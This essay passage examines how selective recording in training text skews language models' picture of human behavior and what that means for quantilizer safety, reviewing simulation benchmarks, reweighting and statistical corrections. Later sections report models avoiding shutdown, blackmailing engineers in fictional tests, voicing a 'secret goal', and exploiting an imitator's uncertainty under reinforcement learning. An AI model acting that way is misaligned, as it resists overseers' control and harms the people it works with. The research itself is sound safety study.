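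When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before each prediction, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule, compared with only 0.48 for people's choices. More capable models generally followed the rule more closely, with correlations ranging from 0.57 for the smallest Llama model to 0.94 for GPT-4o.

Liu, Geng and colleagues suggest that edited training text may be responsible, because editors of blog posts, articles and books remove mistakes and bad logic. They did not test this selection account, and their other results give reasons to doubt it. When GPT-4o answered without reasoning first, its correlation with the rule fell to 0.28, below that of people. GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 0.93 to 0.41, and it sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. The training text was the same in both conditions, so it can't be the whole explanation. A model that reasons first can work out which gamble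 is better and then predict that people will choose it.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys. These predictions were less rational than its predictions for people, and they were closer to people's actual choices. GPT-4o could evidently predict less rational choices, but it didn't do so when reasoning about people.

In another part of the study, models and people both saw which set of objects someone had chosen and inferred what that person liked. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, because people interpreting behavior also assume that others act rationally. Writers may therefore describe other people's actions as better reasoned than they were. Text would then be misleading even if the corpus recorded every act.

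On SimBench, extra reasoning did little to improve accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 and GPT-4.1's from 34.6 to 33.1, while two other models improved slightly. Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning is poorly suited to predicting people who answer by rule of thumb.

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) found a more extreme kind of competence in an earlier study, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, in which GPT models played the participants in four classic experiments. In three of them, the largest model reproduced the known findings, including people's obedience in a variant of Stanley Milgram's electric-shock experiment. In the fourth, participants estimated obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminum. With some newer models, most of the simulated participants gave exactly the right answer, 660 degrees Celsius. The researchers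 also asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old thinking about a trip to the moon. The girl in the story divided 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour and got 3,982 hours.

Selective recording could produce this error, since reference books print the melting point of aluminum, while the wrong guesses of people who don't know it are rarely published. But earlier GPT models also learned from published text and did not seem to make the error. Aher and colleagues therefore suspect that post-training meant to make models more truthful caused it. A third possibility is that the earlier models didn't know the melting point. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing the pretrained and post-trained versions of a model that knows the answer.

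*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five post-trained models with 360 people on three psychological tests. In the first, players draw cards from four decks and have to learn by trial that two of them pay more at first but lose in the long run. All five models did better than the people and chose more consistently.

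In the second test, a coin is hidden in one of ten red or blue boxes, and players bet on its color. The models almost always chose the more common color. When the boxes were split six to four, people often chose the less common one and bet cautiously, but they bet more when the odds were better. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet about 90% whatever the odds. Three models scored higher than people, GPT-4o scored about the same, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower, partly because it placed very small bets.

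These results support the prediction less strongly than they appear to, because Li and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as the people, so each model was playing to win. They measured how well models play, which can differ greatly from how models predict people will play. A chess program that beats everyone may still be good at predicting a beginner's blunders. The results matter for a quantilizer only if a model's own skill affects its output when it should be imitating someone else, as it apparently did with the melting point of aluminum.

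### Games in which models do worse than people

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) reports nearly the opposite result for two small post-trained models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each player chose between two options 100 times and saw the outcomes of both options after every choice. In the first game, one option always gave 0 points, and the other gave 1 point 90% of the time but otherwise lost 10. The second game reversed the signs, so the risky option usually lost 1 point but occasionally won 10. In the third and fourth games, one option gave more points on average, and the outcomes of the two options moved either together or in opposite directions.

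The table shows how often people and models chose the option with the higher average payoff. "History" means every prompt listed all earlier results, and "chat" means the results appeared only in the earlier messages.

| Game | People | Gemini, history | Gemini, chat | GPT, history | GPT, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare large loss | 29% | 26% | 15% | 10% | 18% |
| Rare large win | 28% | 16% | 14% | 33% | 49% |
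| Payoffs together | 91% | 96% | 67% | 77% | 59% |
| Payoffs in opposition | 65% | 61% | 50% | 53% | 51% |

People did better than the models in 13 of the 16 comparisons, but the models were easier to predict. Always picking whatever paid more last time would have matched people's choices 67% of the time on average and the models' choices 78% to 91% of the time. People took a longer stretch of experience into account. These models were more consistent than people but less successful, so the results match only part of what the selection account predicts.

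Horowitz and Plonsky required the models to answer with a single character, which left no room for written reasoning. That may be why their results differ from those of Li and colleagues, whose five models were larger and included two built to reason before answering. Liu, Geng and colleagues saw the same contrast within a single model. Across the three studies, whether models look too rational seems to depend a good deal on whether they reason first. As in the tests by Li and colleagues, Horowitz and Plonsky's models were playing for themselves, so their poor play doesn't show that they would predict poor play from people.

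Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of language models experiments designed to reveal human biases. In tasks about preferences, larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers. In tasks about beliefs, they often gave rational ones. Selective recording doesn't obviously predict this difference. The models' competence might predict it, because a question about probabilities often has a correct answer that a capable model can work out, while a question about how much risk to accept has no correct answer.

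The prediction about consistency has the most support. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes groups of models as more cooperative and more alike than groups of people. But copies of one model with the same post-training would tend to be alike whatever text they learned from.

### Simulated experiments with exaggerated effects

In 1986, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked Canadians about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82% called this unfair or very unfair. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, asked GPT-4 the same question, varying the price increase across four levels and the model's assigned political outlook across six, from socialist to libertarian. When assigned left-wing views, GPT-4 called the original increase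 unfair every time. In about half of the 24 combinations of outlook and price, it gave the same answer in all 100 attempts.

Real socialists presumably disagree with one another more than GPT-4's answers suggest. The original study did not report its participants' politics, so nobody can calculate how far GPT-4 exaggerated the difference between left and right. But uniform answers make any difference between groups look clearer than it would among people.

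Variation also affects the usual measure of an effect, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within them. Suppose a model predicts both averages perfectly, and they differ by a quarter of a human standard deviation, but the simulated participants vary only 60% as much as real ones. The simulated effect is then 0.25/0.6, or 0.42, which is two thirds larger than the real effect of 0.25.

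In two studies, models often exaggerated human tendencies, but far from always. In the first two games Horowitz and Plonsky studied, people behaved as if they gave rare events too little weight, and the models exaggerated this bias in six of eight comparisons. People also did 26 percentage points better when payoffs moved together than when they moved in opposition. For the models, this difference ranged from 8 to 35 points, and only one version showed a larger difference than people did. Horton and colleagues tested whether models favor the existing state of affairs, as people do, and found that some did so strongly and others hardly at all.

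Models may also repeat findings from studies in their training text. Horton and colleagues point out that this text includes much of the published research in social science. A model that learned effect sizes from journals would predict effects that are too large, because published effects shrink when other researchers repeat the studies. This error would result from selection in what scientists publish about behavior, not in which ordinary acts people record.

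To test for memorized answers, Horton and colleagues translated the snow shovel question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write twenty new versions, such as one about a bakery that raises the price of bread before a holiday. Ten of the new versions were meant to provoke different answers. They report that the main effects persisted, so GPT-4 wasn't merely reproducing memorized answers to the shovel question. It could still have learned from economics papers that people resent such price rises and applied that to the new versions.

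### Centaur

If published text leaves out ordinary mistakes, training on complete records of behavior should improve a model's predictions of what people do. Binz and colleagues (2025) made Centaur by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-70B on Psych-101, a large collection of trial-by-trial data from psychology experiments that includes every choice a participant made, good or bad. But the data still come only from experiments that someone thought worth running, with people who agreed to take part.

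This training raised the model's SimBench score from 1.2 to 8.5. The score of Minitaur, a smaller model of the same kind, rose from 4.1 to 14.5. SimBench includes many questions unlike laboratory tasks, so these gains suggest that the models learned something general. But both scored below OLMo-2, which reached 15.9 without this training. And since the original Llama had barely beaten a blind guess, some of its improvement may have come from learning to handle questions in this form, which many other models could already do.

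On BehaviorBench, Centaur ranked second of 20 models at matching distributions of answers and 18th at predicting individuals. Its answers had 93% of the human spread. Sampling faithfully from the human distribution is the right choice for a base distribution, but it is bound to make a model look worse at predicting individuals, though Huang and colleagues present the low rank as a weakness. If people's answers follow a normal distribution and nothing is known about a particular person, the best guess is the average, which has a typical error of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 for a random draw from the correct distribution.

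The same arithmetic could also explain why the answers of general-purpose models have a narrow spread. In many BehaviorBench tasks, the model receives some information about a person and predicts that person's answer. If the information accounts for 36% of the variance between people, the best possible guesses would have only 60% of the human standard deviation. Some of these models may have been giving best guesses, while comparing distributions requires random draws from the likely answers.

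Centaur also answered 38% of questions from an economics contest correctly, compared with 66% for the related Llama-3.3-70B. A model trained to reproduce people's behavior may not keep or gain the knowledge needed for other work. Most of the behavior in Psych-101 consists of small decisions in artificial tasks, which are very different from planning a second stall.

Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that a model can predict choices well without identifying why people made them, because different processes can produce the same choices. One person may take a guaranteed $5 over a 60% chance of $10 because she dislikes risk, and another because she doesn't bother to calculate which is worth more on average. The reason matters when the situation changes. If the amounts become $50,000 and $100,000, the second person may do the calculation and change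 her mind. A model that has learned only how often people took the $5 can't predict how many of them would switch.

Huang and colleagues further trained language models on about 650,000 examples from the kinds of data that BehaviorBench uses. For two models, the match to human distributions improved by 46% to 63%, while predictions of individuals improved by only 4% to 12%. The test items were new but came from the same sources as the training examples, so the gains could be smaller in unfamiliar situations.

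### How to tell whether selection is responsible

Neither Centaur nor this later training shows that publication caused the original errors, because both gave models new information about people and practice with a new kind of task at the same time. A model would probably benefit from that information and practice even if its first corpus had been a perfectly fair sample of behavior.

A direct test would vary only how the training text is selected. Researchers could invent a town of shopkeepers with known habits and generate an account of every decision. They would train one small model on a random sample of the accounts and another on an equal number chosen by an imaginary editor who prefers decisions that succeeded. Both models, without any post-training, would then continue the same descriptions of shopkeepers. Because the researchers would know H, T and the recording probabilities, they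 could measure how much of the editor's preference reached the second model's output. None of the studies described here varied the training text in this way. Even if the effect were large, the test would not show how selective real publication is.

Existing data could answer the narrower question of whether models overestimate people's factual knowledge only after post-training. SimBench includes factual quizzes, and Hu and colleagues tested pretrained and post-trained versions of the same models. Their score measures the size of an error but not its direction, so a model that overestimates people's knowledge can score the same as one that underestimates it. For each quiz question, one could instead compare the probability a model gives to the correct answer with the share of people who answered correctly. If the model's probability were too high only after post-training, that would support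 Aher and colleagues' suspicion. If it were already too high in the pretrained version, post-training could not have caused the excess, but selection or the model's own competence still could have.

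## What selection does to a quantilizer's safety, and how it might be corrected

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on the average hidden cost of its base distribution, which selective recording can raise or lower. There are good arguments both that published text is a safer base than ordinary behavior and that it is more dangerous. There is also a case for worrying about something else, such as fiction or post-training.

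### Why edited text might be safer

People usually have longer to think when they write than when they act. A shopkeeper who has just shouted at a supplier can still delete the angry email he starts afterward. Editors correct mistakes, moderators take down threats, and people leave out what would embarrass them. Developers then remove more harmful text. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), researchers used 600,000 samples with safety scores to set their filters, then scored the training data with classifiers. Deleting every harmful page would also have deleted useful history and science, so they generated new versions of such pages that explained the harm.

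One can infer from these practices that impulsive and shameful acts are rarer in T than in H. If so, T has a lower average hidden cost than H, as in the earlier case where gamblers kept quiet. Sanitized accounts may help too, because a system that samples written plans does what the text describes, even if the writer did something else. If a builder leaves a bribe out of his account of how he won a contract, a system that follows his account won't pay one.

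But writers also leave out precautions. A plan for a sale may not mention checking that the stock has arrived, because shopkeepers do that without thinking. A system that followed the plan exactly could advertise goods the shop doesn't have.

Removing harmful text also doesn't reliably produce a safer model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text related to biological threats left models ignorant of the subject, even after people tampered with them. But in two earlier studies, models trained without toxic text and then given safety training were sometimes easier to attack with certain prompts than models trained on unfiltered text. One hypothesis is that a model must understand harmful behavior to avoid it. These studies tested deliberate attacks on post-trained models, so they are weak evidence about what a pretrained model writes when nobody is attacking it.

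### Why published text might be more dangerous

The organizational researcher Jerker Denrell has argued that anyone who looks only at successful companies will associate risk with success, for the same reason that a record of outstanding outcomes contains many gambles. According to Stanford GSB (2004), the business school where he then taught, he asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had also looked at failures, and they said they hadn't because they were interested in success.

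Denrell's argument about managers can be extended to a model that learns from the same books and articles. Bold successes and persuasive plans gain weight in T, while acts that limit damage lose weight. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people who begin a risky plan abandon it, some of them after asking a colleague, and that those who complete it are ten times as likely to leave a record. People then complete the plan 40% of the time in life but 87% of the time in text.

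The severity of selection may matter as much as its direction. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show that the average skill of those who survive selection can rise at first and later fall, even when skilled people take as many risks as others. In a simple example, half of a group of traders are skilled, and one trader in a hundred, skilled or not, has an enormous stroke of luck. A mild test that 80% of skilled traders and 40% of the others pass leaves a group that is 67% skilled. A test so hard that only the very lucky pass leaves a group that is 50% skilled, as at the start.

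Both views of text could therefore be right about different parts of a corpus, depending on how hard it was to get into print.

### Fiction, malicious text and post-training

The arguments so far assume that a model's harmful output comes mainly from true accounts of what people did. But a corpus also contains thrillers, propaganda, instructions for fraud and a lot of writing about AI.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how much writing about AI in the training text affects a model's behavior. They compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most text about AI, using a list of terms that flagged about 9% of documents. The other two learned from ordinary web text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AI systems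 behaving badly (for one model) or well (for the other) in high-stakes situations. The models then answered questions as an AI assistant, choosing between an acceptable action and a harmful but tempting one, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often they chose the harmful action.

| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
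| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The artificial documents described situations like those in the first set of questions, but none covered the second set. The good examples helped on both sets, while the bad ones made a difference only on the first. All four models then received the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, while the model trained with good examples chose it 9% of the time.

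A model that answered at random would choose the harmful action half the time, so the 45% and 51% may reflect near-random choice more than a learned preference for harm. Random choice is a weaker explanation for the drop to 9%. The drop also shows that a small change in a corpus can greatly change what a model does, as anyone worried about selective recording would expect.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argue that a pretrained model learns to simulate the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its corpus, and that post-training refines one of these characters, the assistant. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about hiding its "secret goal", the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues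 think it very unlikely that post-training encouraged that goal. The researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal, so the result shows where the model found the details, but not how often it would invent such a goal unprompted.

Marks and colleagues also discuss experiments in which training a model to write insecure code made it express a wish to harm people. When the requests in the training examples were explicitly for insecure code, the model did not become generally malicious. On their account, someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways, while someone who follows an instruction need not be. If so, a modest amount of malicious text in post-training could do more damage than we would expect from its share of the training data.

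*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Jermyn also proposed the text-based quantilizer. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying they believe the blackmail came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself.

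None of this research compares the effect of fiction or post-training with that of selective recording, so the claim that selection matters little beside them is an inference. Extending the gamblers example shows when it would be true. Selective recording raised the average hidden cost there from 0.5 to 3.33. Suppose 2% of a model's continuations are villains' plans from thrillers, each with a hidden cost of 1,000. The average then rises from 3.33 to about 23, an increase about seven times as large as the one from selective recording. The two increases would be equal if villains' plans made up about 0.3% of the output.

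Post-training matters less for Jermyn's proposal, which uses a pretrained model. The experiments on AI characters are only indirectly relevant, because the proposal's prompt describes a good person rather than an AI assistant. But Jermyn worried that a model might produce a deceptive AI posing as a biologist, and a corpus full of stories about deceptive AI makes that more likely.

### Measuring cost against recording

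Whether text is safer or more dangerous than conduct depends, by the covariance result, on whether costly acts are more or less likely than others to reach the corpus. To find out, someone would have to measure hidden cost and recording for the same acts. A study could take four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of acts from a list that doesn't depend on publication, such as a register of businesses or a funder's list of projects.
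2. Ask judges who don't know which acts became public to estimate the hidden cost of each.
3. Search the corpus for an account of each act.
4. Compare the average cost of the acts found there with the average for the whole sample.

The sample would have to be large. If 3% of acts reach the corpus, the judges must assess 10,000 acts to find about 300 that did. If one act in a hundred is harmful and recording has nothing to do with harm, about three of those 300 will be harmful, and any number from zero to six would be unsurprising. Even a sample this large would therefore reveal only a strong connection between harm and recording.

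Comparing averages can also mislead, because a quantilizer doesn't sample from the whole distribution. In the following invented case, people keep quiet about impulsive harm but talk about bold harm.

| Act | Hidden cost | Instances | Records | Share of H | Share of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 500 | 30 | 5% | 10.3% |
| Ordinary | 0 | 8,500 | 255 | 85% | 87.9% |
| Impulsive | 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 10% | 1.7% |

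Selection can lower the average hidden cost of acts and still make a quantilizer more harmful. The average is 1.5 in H and 1.2 in T, so the ceiling that the theorem guarantees for a 0.1-quantilizer falls from 15 to about 12. Suppose the proxy score ranks bold acts first and impulsive ones last. The quantilizer then acts boldly half the time over H, at an average cost of 5, and every time over T, which doubles the cost to 10. A useful study would therefore also compare costs among the acts with the highest proxy scores.

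Lee suggests another test, which looks directly at the model's errors. Registries list many clinical trials whether or not anyone publishes the results, so researchers could calculate how far the published success rate exceeds the true one in several medical fields. If models overestimated success most in the fields with the largest excess, selective publication would be a likely cause. But the fields would also differ in other ways, such as how much text there is about each.

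### Asking the model for an ordinary person

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt so that it describes, for example, an ordinary shopkeeper on an ordinary day instead of a good or extremely capable person. Whether this works depends on how recording varies among the people who fit the description.

Let X stand for everything the prompt specifies. If the model predicts its corpus perfectly, the probability that it describes behavior b is

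T(b | X) = H(b | X)s(b, X)/s̄(X),

where s(b, X) is the chance that an instance of b reaches the corpus when X is true, and s̄(X) is its average over what such people do. The result equals H(b | X) only if s(b, X) is the same for every behavior that people in this group engage in. The prompt has to account for everything that links recording to behavior.

A prompt can sometimes correct for selection. In the earlier example of rich and poor towns, a classifier kept more stories from rich towns, but within each kind of town its choices didn't depend on how people behaved. Specifying the kind of town in the prompt would therefore give the right rate of deferred payment, 10% or 30%.

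In the gamblers example, it can't. Suppose ordinary people act cautiously 65% of the time, make an ordinary attempt 32% of the time and gamble 3% of the time, and each act has the same probability of being recorded as before. Out of 10,000 acts, the corpus will include 65 cautious ones, 128 ordinary attempts and 60 gambles. A model that conditions perfectly on the prompt will gamble 24% of the time, which is better than 33% but still eight times the true rate.

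The wording of the prompt can raise the share of gambles further. Writers often call someone ordinary to set up something extraordinary that happens to them. Suppose the word "ordinary" appears in 5% of accounts of caution and of ordinary attempts, but in 20% of accounts of gambles. In the original corpus of 300 records, that is 3 accounts of caution, 7 of ordinary attempts and 20 of gambles. Asking for an ordinary person therefore doubles the share of gambles, from a third to two thirds.

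In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn suggests that asking for people who are generally plausible in the training distribution might reliably produce the intended kind of person. But in a corpus where a third of the accounts describe gambles, gamblers are plausible too, so this request would not exclude them.

It might be better to prompt for a kind of document instead of a kind of person. The corpus may contain some complete records, such as a shop's daily log in which the owner had to write something every evening. Whether a day appears in such a log hardly depends on what the owner did that day, so a prompt that looks like the start of one would lead the model to sample behavior at the right frequencies. But the model would need to have seen enough logs to learn those frequencies, and developers' filters tend to remove such text.

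### Reweighting the records

Someone who knows the probability s(b) that each behavior b is recorded can reverse the selection by counting each record 1/s(b) times. In the gamblers example, a cautious record counts 100 times, an ordinary attempt 25 times and a gamble 5 times. The 60 cautious records then stand for 6,000 acts, the 140 ordinary ones for 3,500 and the 100 gambles for 500, which are the true numbers.

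A developer could apply the weights to documents before training, or to a model's output afterward. If applied to output, the system would keep every cautious plan, a quarter of the ordinary attempts and a twentieth of the gambles, and quantilize only those. It would keep a third of all samples, so getting ten usable plans would require about thirty samples. It would also need a way to classify each plan correctly.

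The weights make the estimate less precise, because a few heavy records dominate it. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the square of the total weight divided by the total of the squared weights:

10,000²/(60 × 100² + 140 × 25² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 145.

The 300 records give an effective sample of about 145 unselected ones, or 48%. Stronger selection would reduce this much further. If only one cautious act in a thousand had reached the corpus, there would be six such records, each counted 1,000 times, and the effective sample would fall to 16 out of 246.

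The larger obstacle is that nobody knows s(b) for most behavior, and any error in s(b) carries over into the corrected distribution. If the developer believes that 10% of gambles reach the corpus when 20% do, each gamble counts twice as much as it should, and the estimated rate of gambles is 9.5% instead of 5%. Even correct weights cannot restore a behavior that never reached the corpus. If cautious acts were missing, the corrected distribution would be 87.5% ordinary attempts and 12.5% gambles.

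Recorded instances of a behavior may also differ from unrecorded ones. Weighting gambles down to 5% corrects their share, but the descriptions of gambles still come mostly from people who planned or wrote well. Correcting that would require a separate weight for each kind of gamble.

### Bounds on the true rate

When s(b) is unknown, we can still use the corpus to bound the true rate. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, which assumes as little as possible about missing data. In the gamblers example, 3% of acts reach the corpus and a third of those are gambles, so recorded gambles make up 1% of all acts. The true rate of gambles is therefore between 1%, if none of the unrecorded 97% of acts were gambles, and 98%, if all of them were.

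These bounds are correct but nearly useless to a designer. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks gambles first would gamble between 10% and 100% of the time. A bigger corpus wouldn't narrow this range, because it depends on the share of acts that went unrecorded. Calculating the range also requires knowing the 3%, which requires a count of all the acts.

Modest assumptions considerably narrow the possible range for the true rate of gambles. Suppose we are confident that gambles are at least as likely as other acts to reach the corpus, but no more than 20 times as likely. The true rate is then at most the recorded rate of 33%. The recorded odds of a gamble are 1 to 2, and dividing them by 20 gives a lower bound of 1 to 40, or about 2.4%. This range is still wide, but it depends on assumptions that people can state and dispute.

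### Heckman's correction

James Heckman's correction, from the 1970s, can produce a single estimate instead of a range, but it needs much stronger assumptions. Researchers commonly use it to estimate what people could earn when the data include wages only for those who have jobs.

Suppose we want to know the average amount that shopkeepers stake on a new venture. In Heckman's model, each venture has a stake and also a newsworthiness that nobody observes directly, and it reaches the corpus if its newsworthiness is above some threshold. The two quantities follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and the stakes have standard deviation σ. The average recorded stake is then

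true average + ρσλ,

where λ is the average newsworthiness of the recorded ventures, in standard deviations above the mean. It depends only on the share that reaches the corpus. When that share is 3%, λ is 2.27, and when it is 10%, λ is 1.76.

We can't separate the true average from ρσλ using the recorded average alone. We also need something that changes the chance of recording but not the behavior. Suppose one of two similar towns has a local newspaper, so 10% of its ventures reach the corpus, compared with 3% in the other. The recorded stakes average $30.50 in the newspaper town and $33.60 in the other. The difference of $3.10 must equal ρσ times the difference in λ, which is 0.51, so ρσ is about 6. In the town without a newspaper, λ is 2.27, so subtracting 6 × 2.27 from $33.60 gives a true average of about $20.

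The method assumes that whether a town has a newspaper is unrelated to how much people stake. If shopkeepers in the newspaper town really stake $1 more, perhaps because newspapers survive in richer towns, their recorded average is $31.50. The same calculation then gives an estimated true average of about $24 for both towns, although the real averages are $20 and $21. A $1 difference between the towns therefore makes the estimate $3 or $4 too high.

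The normal distribution is a strong assumption too. With 3% of ventures recorded, the correction depends on the shape of the far end of the distribution, and checking that shape would require data on the missing 97%. If a few people stake enormous sums, the result can be badly wrong. We also need to know what share of ventures in each town reached the corpus, which requires a list of those that didn't, and a corpus doesn't contain one.

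Even when it works, Heckman's method gives only a corrected average. A quantilizer samples individual plans, so a developer would still have to turn that average into a weight for each plan.

### Collecting behavior that nobody selected

All these corrections need information from outside the corpus, but a fairly small amount can help a lot. If researchers observed a random sample of 400 acts from the gamblers' population, they would expect to see about 20 gambles. They could then conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate was between about 3% and 8%, whereas the corpus alone allowed anything from 1% to 98%. Dividing each behavior's share of the sample by its share of T would also give the missing weights for adjusting the model's output.

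Researchers could get such a sample by sitting with people at work during randomly chosen hours, or by using complete logs, in which software saves every step whether or not it succeeded. They could also ask people to share all of their chats, or use organizations' email archives. Centaur was trained on a similar sample of small choices made in laboratories.

Each source still has some selection. A shop's till records every sale but not the conversation that led to it. Employers who let observers in may run better workplaces than those who refuse. Perhaps the best-known public email archive comes from Enron, an American energy company. It is unusually complete, with many dull messages among those of about 150 people, many of them senior managers. But it became public because the company collapsed in a fraud and regulators investigated it, so it doesn't show how a typical company works.

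Lee wants scientists to publish their failures in a structured form, but warns that a flood of low-effort reports could be worse than leaving failures unpublished. Scientists also have reasons not to take part, including the extra work, competition and intellectual property. Lee therefore proposes that each field set a standard for which failures are worth publishing. That would help people who want to know what doesn't work, but it would still leave out experiments that were dropped because they were going nowhere, and a base distribution needs to include that sort of behavior.

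Privacy is the main reason such collections are rare. Someone who agrees to share her chats can't consent for the other people in them. Removing names doesn't protect a person whose neighbors would recognize the story, and a language model trained on the text may repeat passages it has memorized. A partial solution is to keep the text secure and publish only how often people did each thing. Those counts are enough for reweighting, but not for training a model.

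Asking for consent is fair to the participants but selects among them. Suppose that one shopkeeper in a hundred cheats customers, and that half of the honest ones agree to share their records but only one cheat in twenty does. Cheats then make up 0.1% of the sample instead of 1%. Consent therefore works like another stage of recording, with its own s(b).

People also behave differently when they know someone is watching. They may cheat less, follow rules they normally ignore, or ask fewer questions to look competent. This is a source of error in measuring H, but it can make a quantilizer safer, because the guarantee uses the average cost of whatever distribution the system samples from. If shopkeepers under observation overcharge one time in 1,000 instead of one time in 100, a model that behaves like a watched shopkeeper has a tenth of the average cost. The benefit would disappear if the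 model learned to act differently whenever the prompt described a shop where no one was watching.

### How many harmless observations are enough

Small samples are much less useful for rare harms. If researchers observe 400 acts and none is harmful, the true rate of harm could still be about 0.75%, because at that rate 400 acts would include no harmful ones about 5% of the time. (Three divided by the number of observations approximates this limit.) A 0.1-quantilizer can make a harmful act ten times as likely, so the rate of harm could be as high as 7.5%.

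| Observations, none harmful | Highest rate compatible with them | After quantilizing at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.75% | 7.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% |

Carey's experiments used 901 demonstrations for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. Two people produced the Hopper set in about four hours because each run was short, but watching 3,835 people plan a second stall would take years. Even if all 3,835 Hopper demonstrations had been harmless, a 0.1-quantilizer's rate of harm could still be 0.8%.

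The calculation also assumes that the observations are independent. If the 400 acts come from 20 people, and cheats cheat whenever they can, the researchers have only 20 independent observations, and up to 14% of people could be cheats.

Even when a sample of user reports contains no failures, many could remain in the threads that weren't sampled. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) examines 7,075 public threads about seven programs for training AI models. A keyword search for 13 known training failures found 648 threads, and a reader confirmed that 48 of them reported a failure the user had seen. A random sample of 250 of the remaining threads contained no such reports. That result is compatible with a rate as high as 1.2%, which would mean up to 77 more reports among the roughly 6,400 threads the search excluded, more than the 48 confirmed. The paper therefore treats its counts as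 lower bounds and adds that users may have met a failure even if no thread mentions it.

To put an upper limit on the average hidden cost, one needs to know M, the cost of the worst possible act. After n observations without harm, the average hidden cost could still be as high as 3M/n, and a quantilizer's could be as high as 3M/(nq). If M is a million and the designer will accept an average cost of 10 at q = 0.1, the study needs three million harmless observations. If M has no limit, no number of observations is enough. Estimating k from a sample therefore requires a limit on M, although Carey's theorem does not.

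Designers could instead examine the model's output, since that is what the guarantee applies to. They can generate 300,000 plans far more easily than they can observe 300,000 people. Examining the output avoids the question of how T differs from H, but someone still has to judge each plan and may overlook the same harms that the designers did.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that when people query models billions of times a day, even very rare harmful outputs will occur. They propose an efficient way to estimate how often a model produces them. At a billion queries a day, an output with a probability of one in 100 million appears ten times, and a 0.1-quantilizer could raise that to 100.

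### Situations with no precedent

Even complete, unselected records would cover only situations that have already happened. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study what happens when a system that has learned to imitate trusted people faces something new. They analyze an ideal imitator, which considers every computer program that could explain the people's behavior and gives more weight to shorter ones. One such program acts just like the people until some new event occurs, then does whatever maximizes reward. It fits their past behavior as well as an accurate model of them does, so the imitator can't rule it out.

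If the switch adds 20 bits to the length of the program, the imitator gives it a weight of about one in a million, even though the people it imitates would never act that way. A 0.1-quantilizer could raise this to one in 100,000, and the act might be catastrophic. Cohen and colleagues analyze reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the imitator, which they describe as closely related to quantilization. They prove that collecting more data improves the protection extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring. When they trained a language model by reinforcement learning under such a penalty, it exploited the imitator's uncertainty, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. Real models only approximate the ideal imitator, so their risk may be higher or lower than the theorem implies.

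Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Published text would contain too few examples of people doing this for a model to learn the habit, so designers would have to build it in. In theory, such an imitator avoids the problem, but an exact version would take too much computation to run, and they do not yet have a practical approximation to test.
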